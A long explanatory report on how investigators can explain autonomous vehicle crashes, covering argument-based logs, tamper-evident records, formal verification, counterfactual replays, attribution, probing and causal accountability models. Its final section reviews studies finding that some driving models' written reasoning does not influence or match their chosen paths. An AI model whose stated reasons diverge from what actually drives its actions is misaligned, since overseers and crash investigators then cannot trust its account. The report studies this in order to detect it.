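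These results apply most directly to networks that learn concepts without labels. Engineers commonly train object detectors on images with the pedestrians and vehicles labeled by people, which makes a detector's "pedestrian" concept more likely to match actual pedestrians. But labels can be wrong, and in BDD-OIA, poor labels for the concepts behind left turns caused every version of the system to learn those concepts badly.

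Shortcuts are also hard to measure. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) warns that applying a published definition from this field to a real, varied benchmark produces a wrong and unstable number. A method in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) has the more modest aim of making the system less certain about concepts that its training could not distinguish. An investigator who saw low confidence in "red light" would at least know not to accept the premise without checking it.

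### What finding the false premise achieves

Supporters of argument-based records can reply that finding the false premise is useful even if nobody knows why the network produced it. If the rules would have made the vehicle brake for a moving object, the investigator can concentrate on perception. Engineers can search other vehicles' records for the same premise and compare it with the footage. Even before they understand the network, they can add a safeguard, such as a rule to slow down when a nearby object's classification keeps changing.

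To go further, the investigator has to rerun the perception network on the stored sensor data, using the exact version that was in the vehicle. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safeguard in which the vehicle's computer regularly calculates a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, of the network's weights, its detection thresholds and the table that links its outputs to class names. If the hash differs from a trusted one, the vehicle logs the time and switches to a backup perception module. The investigator would then know to test the backup instead of the main network.

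A rerun can confirm that the network misclassified the object, and tests with altered images can show what would have changed the result. Explaining the error further requires investigating the network from outside, as one would investigate a learned controller.

None of this helps when the perception system detected nothing. Manas and colleagues describe a method that might help, which uses knowledge of typical driving scenes to infer objects the sensors may have missed. In tests on two driving data sets, its top suggestion for a missing object was right 87% of the time. A vehicle could use such suggestions as premises for driving cautiously, but they would be guesses from context and could miss an unusual object.

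### Did the arguments choose the action?

A recorded argument with true premises and sensible rules explains an action only if the system used that argument to select the action while it was running. Suppose a learned controller steers a vehicle while a separate module builds arguments from the same camera images. The arguments might agree with the controller's actions almost every time, because both depend on the same scene, but they would have no effect on the steering.

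The layout of the software is useful evidence of which component made a decision, but it can mislead. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* describes a robot design that lets components communicate directly to avoid bottlenecks, as long as the central decision-making unit receives the same information. This keeps the record complete, but it does not prove that the central unit made every decision. Bringsjord and colleagues raise the related concern that other software can bypass a robot's ethical safeguards if engineers install them above the operating system. They want the safeguards built into the operating system.

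An investigator could test whether the arguments selected the action by replaying the decision:

1. Load the same software, sensor data and timing, and check that the replay produces the recorded arguments and action.
2. Pick an accepted argument and use the recorded attacks and priorities to work out which action should follow without it.
3. Replay the decision with that argument blocked but the sensor data unchanged.
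4. Compare the new action with the prediction.

The sensor data must stay the same because a hidden learned controller might be using them too. If the investigator deleted the radar data, that controller might stop braking, and the arguments would wrongly appear to have caused the change. The software must also not rebuild the blocked argument from the same data a moment later.

In the braking example, the vehicle brakes because argument D (the radar shows the same motion) defeats argument C (reflections make the track unreliable). C would otherwise defeat B, the argument for braking. Blocking D should therefore make the vehicle continue.

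The test also needs changes that should make no difference, since a faulty replay might alter the action whatever the investigator removed. For example, blocking C should leave the vehicle braking. Investigators can also add arguments. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) proves that an accepted argument stays in the grounded extension if the added argument does not attack it directly or indirectly (through a chain with an odd number of attacks).

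| Change in the replay | Chain of attacks to B | New grounded extension | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add E, "the lidar has a filter for reflections", which attacks C | E → C → B, two attacks | {E, D, B} | Brake |
| Add E, "the radar is faulty", which attacks D | E → D → C → B, three attacks | {E, C, A} | Continue |

If the actions match the predictions over many recorded moments, the arguments very probably selected those actions. A mismatch is harder to interpret. A vehicle that brakes even with D blocked may have a hidden controller, a legitimate emergency reflex, or a fallback that brakes when the arguments don't determine an action. The investigator must compare only the first decision, because once the replayed vehicle continues instead of braking, the recorded images no longer match its position. Comparing later decisions requires a simulator.

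The manufacturer would have to supply a working copy of the software with a way to block individual arguments, so designers would have to plan for the test before any accident.

### Rankings, long records and altered logs

Designers set many of the priorities and strengths that decide which argument wins. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that OSCAR, Pollock's program, starts from a list of statements whose strengths someone has already assigned. In the braking example without the radar, such strengths would decide whether the argument about reflections is strong enough to stop the vehicle from braking.

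An investigator can vary these numbers and see where the action changes. If a small adjustment changes the action, the decision depended on a number that someone needs to justify. Manas and colleagues describe a clearer way to set priorities, using a "rulebook" that ranks driving rules. For example, avoiding a collision outranks staying in the centre of the lane. In one version, any two rules can be compared. This makes the ranking easier to criticise, but the reasons for it will be in design documents and engineers' memories, not in the vehicle's record.

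The record may also be too large to read. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second, with 200 arguments for each, produces 7.2 million arguments an hour, though most would repeat earlier ones. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* warns that too much detail could delay an operator's decisions at a critical moment, and suggests adjusting explanations to the person's role and the time available. An accident investigator has more time and can search the record for the arguments relevant to one action. Investigators still need access to the full record, because a search for arguments about braking could miss a premise that no argument used, and that premise may reveal a missing rule.

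Someone with an interest in the outcome might alter the log. A common protection is hash-chaining, in which the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

The hash function H produces a fingerprint for each entry. Changing an entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, so anyone with the original fingerprints can detect the alteration. But *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that an administrator can tamper with the list of fingerprints if it is held on a single system. The paper also distinguishes detecting an alteration from establishing who was responsible.

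Keeping evidence outside the manufacturer's control makes tampering harder. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews a scheme in which the vehicle sends its recorder data to the manufacturer as usual, uploads a second copy to a cloud server, and sends proof of storage to a nearby vehicle. None of these safeguards shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. A module that invented arguments to fit a learned controller's actions would produce an intact chain, so the replay test is still necessary.

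### Good reasoning from a false belief

A valid argument can make a bad decision look reasonable. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues imagine engineers taking the network that confuses pedestrians with red lights and reusing it in an autonomous ambulance, which is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and keeps driving. Its record would contain a red light, an emergency, a rule that permits it to ignore the light, and the conclusion that it may go.

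Checking the reasoning would not expose this. Bringsjord and colleagues want every inference, including non-deductive ones such as analogies, to follow a pattern that a program can verify. Such a check would catch a step that broke the rules, but every step in the ambulance's argument follows them. A reader who had not seen the footage might conclude that the ambulance behaved correctly.

An investigator can guard against this by judging the premises separately from the reasoning. For each important premise, they should ask what evidence the software had against it and whether any rule could have used that evidence. The changing classifications before the Tempe crash were evidence of this kind. If the ambulance's map showed no traffic light at that point, the software had a reason to doubt the red light, and the lack of a rule for using that information is a design fault in addition to the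 original perception error.

### Proving what the software will choose

Formal verification can settle some questions about decision software before an accident. Dennis and colleagues verify agents that use their beliefs and goals to choose among prewritten plans. They prove that the agent never believes something bad is happening, which is weaker than proving that nothing bad happens. Their model checker, AJPF, explores every possible execution of the agent's program while supplying different combinations of the inputs it could receive. It checks the program itself rather than a simplified model.

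Their cruise-control agent tries to drive at the speed limit but must keep a safe distance from the car in front. They proved

□(**A** accelerate → **B** safe)

which means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that the distance is safe. The proof covers odd combinations of inputs, such as a report that the driver is braking and accelerating at once, which a broken sensor might produce. It shows that the goal of reaching the speed limit can never override the safety rule in this program. But a separate part of the system calculates whether the distance is safe, and the proof assumes that it does so correctly. If a sensor error makes the gap look twice as long as it is, the car can accelerate towards the vehicle in front without contradicting the theorem.

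In a search-and-rescue example by Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. They used a model checker to prove that if the robot never believes it has seen the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. This result concerns only the robot's beliefs. To prove that the robot will actually find the person, they had to add three assumptions: the robot detects a person exactly when they share a square, it is always right about its own position, and the person does not move. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

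These explicit assumptions are useful after an accident. If the cruise-control car accelerates into the vehicle ahead, and the investigator establishes that the verified program was running correctly, the agent did not accelerate while believing it was too close. The investigator can therefore start with the distance calculation and the sensors. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) uses the same model checker to test whether a robot's decision-making module meets its contract, a list of guarantees about its behaviour. If every module had a contract, investigators could look for the module that broke its contract.

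Verification is also slow. One proof about a satellite agent with possible thruster failures took nearly 79 minutes and covered 16,609 states. For another proof, Dennis and colleagues allowed only one of the three thrusters to fail, because including the others made the problem too large. The number of cases to check would grow similarly in an argument-based system with fixed rules. Twenty yes-or-no input premises have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion, even ignoring the order in which they arrive.

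Dennis and colleagues would like to prove theorems that include probabilities, because no one can guarantee that sensor data are correct. Their example, which is still about the agent's beliefs, is that if the sensors and the actions are each 98% reliable, then 97% of the time the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) address the missing link between perception and the behaviour of the whole system. They build provably conservative models of a system with a trained perception component, so that a model checker can calculate probabilities for the whole system. They evaluated the method on automatic braking, including a version with the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA driving simulator. Such a guarantee covers only the conditions the model represents, so after a crash an investigator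 would still have to check whether those included the road conditions that day.

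## How are a learned controller's decisions investigated from outside?

Crash investigators can experiment on a controller even when they have no arguments to read. If the controller is a trained network, they may have its recorded inputs and outputs, its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and a copy they can run. The copy is usually the most useful, because they can run it on scenes that differ from the crash in one respect and see whether the action changes.

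The weights alone do not give a reason. One unit in a typical network takes the numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ from the units below it and computes

*h* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* to reduce errors over the whole data set. Every decision uses the same weights, so no weight refers specifically to the cyclist in this crash. An investigator can trace a value of *h* back to the pixels, but the software has no label showing whether that value represents a bicycle or a shadow.

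### Replaying the crash with something changed

The most direct experiment is to rebuild the scene in a simulator, check that the controller crashes again, then change something and rerun the simulation. This helps investigators find out what the crash depended on and what would have prevented it.

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish the problem of reproducing a crash from that of preventing it. In their experiments, a neural network drives a simulated car along a track with 15 to 19 obstacles and hits one of them. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome.

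In one scene from Yaacov and colleagues, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough, but removing 1 and 3 together does. An investigator who removed one obstacle at a time would wrongly conclude that neither 1 nor 3 contributed, just as deleting one argument at a time can hide the effect of two sensors that back each other up. Yaacov and colleagues give each obstacle a degree of responsibility of 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. For obstacle 3, that explanation consists of obstacles 1 and 3, so it scores ½.

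Testing every combination of 18 removable obstacles would take 2¹⁸ runs, or about 262,000. The group's program first tries 50 random removals, uses them to estimate each obstacle's responsibility, and then removes the highest-scoring obstacles first. On tracks with 19 obstacles, it needed between 110 and 2,305 runs, depending on the track, which an investigation could feasibly carry out. A search that tried small sets before large ones needed 286 to 3,169.

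The result is limited as an explanation because the outcome counts as changed if the car no longer hits the same obstacle, even if it hits a different one. A necessary explanation also describes the scene, not the controller. Engineers who learn that obstacles 1 and 3 had to be removed still don't know what to repair in the network, and they can't remove parked cars from real streets.

Investigating a real accident also requires estimating how other road users would have responded if the automated vehicle had acted differently. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a method in which the other vehicle follows a predetermined path while a simulator tests different decisions by the automated one. That is reasonable for the last second before a crash, but over a longer period a human driver would have reacted.

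Some developers now use world models for this purpose. These are networks that generate video of what a car's camera would record after a given manoeuvre. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found a basic fault in the usual way of using them. Let *H* be the video before the manoeuvre, *a*′ the alternative manoeuvre, *F*⁺ what the camera recorded afterwards, and *Y* the video under the alternative. The usual method draws from the first of these distributions, but an investigator needs the second:

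*p*(*Y* | *H*, *a*′)  and  *p*(*Y*ₐ′ | *H*, *F*⁺)

Suppose a car pulled out of a side street just after *H* ends. The first distribution contains no information about that car, so the model may generate a convincing video in which the car never appears. An investigator could then conclude that gentle braking would have avoided the crash, when the video shows no crash only because the other car is missing.

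Zhang and colleagues measured the problem in 186 cases in the CARLA driving simulator, where they could rerun the same world and record the true outcome. They scored each video from 0, if it matched a world without the event, to 1, if it matched the true outcome. Two world models averaged between 0.24 and 0.38. When the group carried over what the camera had recorded, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. The predictions covered only one second, with scripted traffic, so longer reconstructions may well be worse.

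### Which inputs mattered?

Feature attribution is meant to show what a decision depended on by scoring each part of the input for its influence on the output. The investigator picks an output, such as the braking command *y*, calculates a score for each input pixel *x*ᵢ, and displays the scores as a heat map over the camera image. The simplest score is |∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ|, which measures how strongly the command responds to a tiny change in one pixel.

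A saliency map that scores inputs by the effect of tiny changes can fail even in a system with two inputs. Suppose the braking command is min(1, *c* + *r*), where *c* is evidence from the camera and *r* is evidence from the radar, and both equal 1. A tiny change in either leaves the command at 1, so both scores are zero. The map would mark neither input as important, although the vehicle would not have braked if both had been 0.

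These methods have performed poorly on real networks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews earlier findings that some heat maps hardly change when the network's parameters do. In a test that removed the highest-scoring features and retrained the network, several methods did little better than a random ranking. The tests are also unreliable, because their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. None of this evidence comes from driving, but a heat map that hardly depends on the network can't explain its driving decisions.

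*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) adapts attribution to driving networks that turn six camera views into a planned path. It presents the resulting maps as faithful and examines whether they can warn of risky plans. A map could warn of risk without correctly explaining any one crash, so an investigator would need more than evidence that the maps predict risk.

A cruder method is to cover an object in the image and rerun the network. Oh and Lee (2026) did this in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* with networks that process images and text. They had trained the networks on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Covering the objects that caused the accident changed the networks' decisions about as often as covering irrelevant ones, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was covered. This is evidence that the networks were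 not responding selectively to the danger, though the cover itself may have caused part of the effect by making the image unlike those in training.

### The nearest case without a crash

A nearest-counterfactual explanation answers "what would have had to be different?" with the smallest change to the recorded facts that gives another outcome. Wahbi, Mansy and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Explaining Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Cars*, built such a system specifically for accidents:

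1. They simulated cars approaching a stationary obstacle, and three cars meeting at an intersection, while varying features such as whether the brakes worked and how far the obstacle detector reached.
2. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify each record as an accident or not.
3. For a given accident, a program called DiCE searched for similar records that the forest classified as safe.
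4. The system turned the differences into English, for example that the car would not have hit the barrier if its obstacle detector had been working.

To check whether a counterfactual was close to the accident, they summed the differences between the two records, Σ|*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|. For the stationary obstacle, a safe record already in their data was closer to the accident than the counterfactual was, so the test failed, as they acknowledge. The intersection example passed. They chose one example of each at random, which is very little evidence for their overall claim that the explanations are correct.

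The counterfactual for the stationary obstacle also makes little physical sense. In it, the brakes are repaired but the detector's range is cut from 60 to 33 metres. A car doesn't become safer by detecting obstacles later, so the shorter range probably reflects a pattern in the simulated data. More seriously, the system explains the random forest rather than the controller, so two controllers that steered for different reasons but left the same accident records would get the same explanation.

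### Looking for concepts inside the network

Probing comes closest to the question of what the system believed. The investigator runs the network on thousands of scenes that people have labelled as containing a cyclist or not, and saves the activity **h** of one layer each time. A simple classifier, the probe, then learns to predict the label from that activity:

*P*(cyclist) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

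where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, the investigator applies the probe to the activity saved just before the crash. A high value suggests that information about a cyclist had reached that layer.

A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains information about cyclists, but not that this information affected the steering. The network might have been steering by a painted line. To find out, the investigator can shift the activity in the probe's direction **w**, run the rest of the network, and see whether the steering changes. The shift may produce activity that no real scene would, so the investigator should confirm the result by replaying scenes with and without a cyclist. It also helps to train the same probe on a network with random weights. If that probe does nearly as well, the original result is weak evidence about what the trained network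 learned.

### Questioning the program itself

Replays and probes test a limited number of cases. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, describe soid, a tool that can prove what a program would do across a whole range of cases. An investigator can ask it three kinds of question:

- Factual: did the car move in the recorded situation?
- "Might": is there any situation in this range in which the car would have stayed still?
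- "Would": would the car have moved in every situation in this range?

The investigator starts with the values the program logged at a critical moment, for example that the other car was at position 1.376 and signalling right. To ask a counterfactual question, the investigator loosens some of these values, perhaps allowing any position from 1.0 to 1.5. A formula φ describes the resulting range, and a second formula, *F*, describes the actual case so that soid can exclude it.

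A program called KLEE-Float then executes the car's code symbolically, with unknowns in place of the loosened values. Wherever the code branches and the unknowns could satisfy either side, it follows both. The result is a formula Π that describes every path the program could take. The investigator writes the behaviour in question as β, such as "move = 1". Z3, an automatic theorem prover, then checks one of two things:

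- For a "would" question, whether (φ ∧ ¬*F* ∧ Π) → β is true for all values.
- For a "might" question, whether φ ∧ ¬*F* ∧ Π ∧ β is true for at least one set of values.

When a "would" claim is false, Z3 gives a counterexample, which the investigator can use to choose the next question. The surroundings stay fixed after the critical moment, so soid can establish what the car would have decided but not whether the crash would have been avoided.

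Judson and colleagues investigated a simulated crash at an intersection. An automated car without right of way drove into the path of another car, which had signalled right but went straight on. They trained three versions of the automated car with Q-learning, a method in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. The "standard" version lost many points for a crash. The "impatient" version gained points for speed and lost none for a collision. The "pathological" version earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing its journey.

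| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it move in the recorded situation? | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 4 s |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car signalled? | No | Yes | Yes | About 8 s |
| Would it have moved whatever the signal, with the other car anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5? | No | Yes | No | 166 to 220 s |

All three versions took the same recorded action, but their counterfactual answers differ. The standard car's decision depended on the misleading signal, so its crash looks like an accident. The impatient car would have entered regardless, which suggests a design that ignored the risk. The pathological car would have ignored the signal but waited if the other car had been in certain positions. Judson and colleagues suggest asking next whether it would have waited even if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn.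 A yes would be consistent with the car baiting the other driver into its path.

They hope that such questions can separate accidents from honest design failures and from malicious designs. The law often infers people's intentions from their conduct, and they propose treating programs similarly. The inference is weaker for the people behind the program, because an engineer could produce the impatient car through carelessness or indifference, and something like the pathological car by mistake. In this experiment, reading the reward code would reveal the design's purpose much faster than using soid, since the code awards points for collisions. An investigator should also ask the manufacturer for the training code and design documents.

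The work grows quickly as more of the situation is allowed to vary. The program had one feasible path in the recorded situation, three when the signal could vary, and 19 when the position could vary too. Judson and colleagues report that "would" and "might" questions took nearly the same time, which is true of the simpler questions. But with a range of positions, questions about the pathological car took 166 seconds in one form and 280 in the other.

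To use soid, an investigator needs the program's code, a log that matches the real run, and knowledge of what the inputs and outputs mean. The program must also be deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same action. Judson and colleagues left deep neural networks, the kind that process camera images, for future work.

Having the whole program helps when the fault lies outside the trained part. In a second example, a decision tree classifies people's health risk from their body mass index. The surrounding program is written for kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches, which makes the index about 700 times too small. An investigator who tested only the tree would find nothing wrong with it. With soid, they could check whether any weight would have led to a high-risk result, and the tool took four seconds to find such a weight.

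### Adding people and organisations

These experiments on a controller would not reveal that a company supervised its operators badly. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, use structural causal models, which can include people and organisations alongside software. Such a model is a set of variables, each with an equation that calculates its value from its causes. Investigators fill in the facts of an accident, change one variable and recalculate the outcome.

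A much simplified model of the Tempe crash could use three variables. *B* is 1 if the software brakes in time, *H* is 1 if the operator takes over in time, and *C* is 1 if there is a collision:

*C* = (1 − *B*)(1 − *H*)

Both *B* and *H* were 0, so *C* was 1, and changing either to 1 prevents the collision. Investigators can then add causes of each, such as Uber's braking rules for *B* and its supervision of operators for *H*. The equations are only as reliable as the evidence for them, which must come from interviews, documents and tests.

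Kacianka and Pretschner also want to model accountability itself, which has several competing definitions. In one, by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, an agent has power over some area, and a principal has the right to demand an explanation and to punish the agent for refusing to give one. In another, used in business, several people may carry out a task, but exactly one is answerable for it. Kacianka and Pretschner express such definitions as causal patterns and look for them in a system's design, which also helps to decide what to log. They don't argue for any one definition. They warn that blame tends to fall on individuals, even though a so-called pilot error is often a complicated interplay between people and technology.

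### Readable by design, or explained afterwards?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that developers should avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts.

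The weak results for heat maps support her first point. That point is less persuasive against questions about a single decision, because answering them doesn't require a summary of everything the network might do. If a replay shows the car braking with a cyclist present and not braking without one, that tells an investigator something true about the controller, as long as the simulation is accurate, and an answer from soid is exact if its assumptions hold.

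Defenders of learned controllers can also argue that if a learned controller causes fewer deaths than a readable one, insisting on readability means more people die. They can add that investigators can answer more questions about a learned controller than about any human driver, because they can rerun it as often as they like, perhaps exhaustively.

The evidence on performance is mixed. In a driving test by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, making the network more readable by training it on concept labels made its actions slightly less accurate. But Oh and Lee cite studies in which driving models got competitive scores from the car's own motion and navigation signals, without any camera images. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a network responds properly to what is on the road.

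Exhaustive questioning is realistic only for small inputs. Letting a single coordinate vary raised soid's running time from seconds to minutes, and one colour image at Zhang and colleagues' resolution of 576 by 320 pixels contains 552,960 numbers. Investigators can only test a sample of the possible inputs to a controller that works from camera images. Rudin's case is therefore strongest for the choice between manoeuvres, where the inputs are already named facts such as "the object is moving". It is weaker for perception, because nobody has a short list of rules for recognising a cyclist from pixels.

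### The braking decision without arguments

Suppose a network replaces the four arguments in the braking example. It receives the camera, lidar and radar data and outputs a braking command. The vehicle brakes for the object near its lane and is hit by the car behind. The investigator replays the moment with and without the reflections, and with and without radar confirmation that the object is moving.

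The network might give the same results as the arguments did, but for a different reason. For example, training could have produced the equivalent of a points system, with two points for a clear lidar track, one for a track with reflections and one more if the radar agrees. The vehicle would brake at two or more.

| Reflections | Radar confirms motion | Result from the arguments | Result from the points |
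|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brake | 1 + 1 = 2, brake |
| Yes | No | Continue | 1 + 0 = 1, continue |
| No | Yes | Brake | 2 + 1 = 3, brake |
| No | No | Brake | 2 + 0 = 2, brake |

The investigator learns from these replays that the radar changed the decision when there were reflections. They can't tell whether the radar evidence countered an objection to the track, as in the argument graph, or only added support. Further tests might distinguish these two possibilities, but other rules would still fit the results. The distinction affects the repair. If engineers decide that radar should not cancel doubts about the lidar, they can change one rule in the argument system, but they would have to retrain the network and test it again.

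| Review question | What the investigator can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The inputs and the braking command, from the log and a rerun | Little, if the log is complete |
| Why did it happen? | With reflections present, the command depended on the radar | How the network combined the radar with the lidar |
| What did the system believe? | A probe may find a signal for "moving object" | Whether braking depended on that signal, unless changing it changes the command |
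| Which alternatives did it consider? | Scores for other manoeuvres, if the network produces them | Whether it evaluated any alternative, if it outputs only one command |
| Why did it reject them? | The smallest change to the scene that would have made it continue | Whether anything in the network counted as an objection to continuing |
| What change would prevent a repeat? | Whether a retrained network brakes in this scene and in variations of it | Whether retraining caused errors in scenes that nobody tested |

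## Can a learned controller's written reasoning serve as its justification?

Some newer driving networks, called vision-language-action models, produce a written reason with each action, which might spare investigators many of these experiments. Such a model takes in camera images, the vehicle's recent movements and sometimes a navigation instruction. It then writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory, the path for the vehicle to follow over the next few seconds. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available model with 10 billion parameters, plans 6.4 seconds ahead and writes a single sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane."

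This sentence has a premise and a conclusion, so it looks like an argument. The equivalent in the braking example would be "Brake because the object is moving into our lane." An investigator who found that sentence in the log would still need to know whether it had anything to do with the braking.

The order of the outputs doesn't settle this. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe these models as working in two steps. If *x* stands for the images, the vehicle's history and any instructions, *c* for the text and *a* for the trajectory, then

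*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*)  and  *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

where ~ means that the model draws the output from a probability distribution. The text comes first, but *x* is also an input to the second step. Training can therefore produce a network that steers by the images and ignores the text. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, call this the core risk of models that describe the scene in words: the text may look like reasoning even when a separate part of the system produced the action.

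### Giving the model a different reason

One way to test whether the written reasoning controls the car's path is to replace the text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the path changes. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) did this in *CausalDriveBench* for a scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They inserted five texts in turn. In one, a pedestrian was approaching the crosswalk; in another, the light had turned red and the car had to brake immediately; the other three called for accelerating, turning left and turning right, respectively. If the text controlled the path, the five texts should have produced five clearly different paths. The group also hid the camera images, the vehicle's history or both, in case the text mattered more when the model had less information.

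| Inputs available besides the text | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD (another driving model) | Two general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and history | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cameras only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| History only | No effect | Some effect | Unusable paths |
| Neither | No effect | Clear effect | Unusable paths |

Removing all the text while keeping the cameras and history left Alpamayo's path essentially unchanged and altered OpenREAD's slightly. Chembu and colleagues call the text "functionally decorative" with respect to the action.

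They present the test as an existence proof, and a single scene can't support more than that. A good driver in that scene would also ignore some of the texts. The cameras showed a green light, so braking because of a sentence about a red one would be a mistake. This objection doesn't apply when the cameras are hidden, and then the text affected OpenREAD but still not Alpamayo.

Manalu and colleagues used hundreds of scenes and measured how far the paths moved. They tested Alpamayo 1.5, its predecessor Alpamayo-R1, and two other driving models, AutoVLA and ORION. They edited each model's own text in five ways: deleting it, replacing it with meaningless filler, having a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, negating the decision with a template, and swapping in a decision from another scene. A network may react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each text without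 changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of that. For an edit *T*, the result is

Δ_T = D(*a*_T, *a*_self) − D(*a*_paraphrase, *a*_self)

where D is the average distance between two paths and *a*_self is the path that goes with the unedited text. As a yardstick, they blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved then. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that movement, calculated from their averages.

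| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Rewrite decision | Negate decision | Swap decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, 349 NVIDIA scenes | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| Alpamayo-R1, same scenes | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| AutoVLA, same scenes | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| AutoVLA, 799 DriveLM scenes | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| ORION, 799 DriveLM scenes | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |

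For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of normal text mattered more than its content. Removing AutoVLA's text moved its path a good deal, but using text with a decision from another scene hardly moved it at all. For Alpamayo 1.5, the content mattered more. Deleting its text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, while rewriting the decision moved the path by an extra 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end point.

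Alpamayo's text probably repeats what the images already provide in most cases, so removing it changes little, while wrong text adds information that conflicts with the images. An investigator who only tried deleting the text would therefore conclude, probably wrongly, that it has no effect.

The percentages compare how far the path moved with how far it moved when the cameras were blanked. Blanking the cameras leaves the model unable to see the road, so a different sentence wouldn't be expected to move the path as far. A car that switched from a one-metre nudge to the left to a one-metre nudge to the right would have followed its new text completely, yet could still score well below 100%. The 19% therefore isn't the share of the decision that depended on the text. A better baseline would be how far the path should have moved if the car had carried out the new decision.

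### Conflicting results for Alpamayo

A third group, at Uber AV Labs, also intervened on the models' text and concluded that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning is "strongly causal" (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *VLADriveBench*).

| Test | Models whose text the researchers changed | Scenes | Effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chembu and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5, OpenREAD, two general-purpose models | One real scene | None |
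| Manalu and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo-R1, AutoVLA, ORION | 349 real scenes for Alpamayo | Moderate |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ORION and two Alpamayo models | CARLA driving simulator | Strong |

Differences between the scenes may explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues found that the text's influence depended on visual salience, meaning how conspicuous things are in the images. The text may have little influence when the images show a green light at an open intersection. But this doesn't explain why the text didn't influence Alpamayo when Chembu and colleagues hid the cameras as well.

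A null result is also hard to interpret without evidence that the inserted text reached the part of the network that plans the path. Manalu and colleagues checked their procedure by inserting each model's own unedited text in the same way. Including a text already known to change the path would make the check stronger. Until someone repeats the tests on the same scenes with the same procedure, the claim that Alpamayo's text has no effect on its driving looks too strong.

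The results for ORION are more consistent. Manalu and colleagues found that rewriting its decision had no more effect than a paraphrase, and Nguyen and colleagues call its text epiphenomenal, meaning a by-product that doesn't influence the action. This may be because ORION's planner works from an internal signal instead of the written text. In another part of CausalDriveBench, Chembu and colleagues asked models to plan for a changed situation, such as a light turning red. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of 1,000 cases.

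### Why a matching sentence proves little

Checking whether a sentence matches the path is much easier than checking whether it influenced the path. Manalu and colleagues checked for a match in scenes where the text said the car would go left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 NVIDIA scenes. The path matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about what a coin toss would give.

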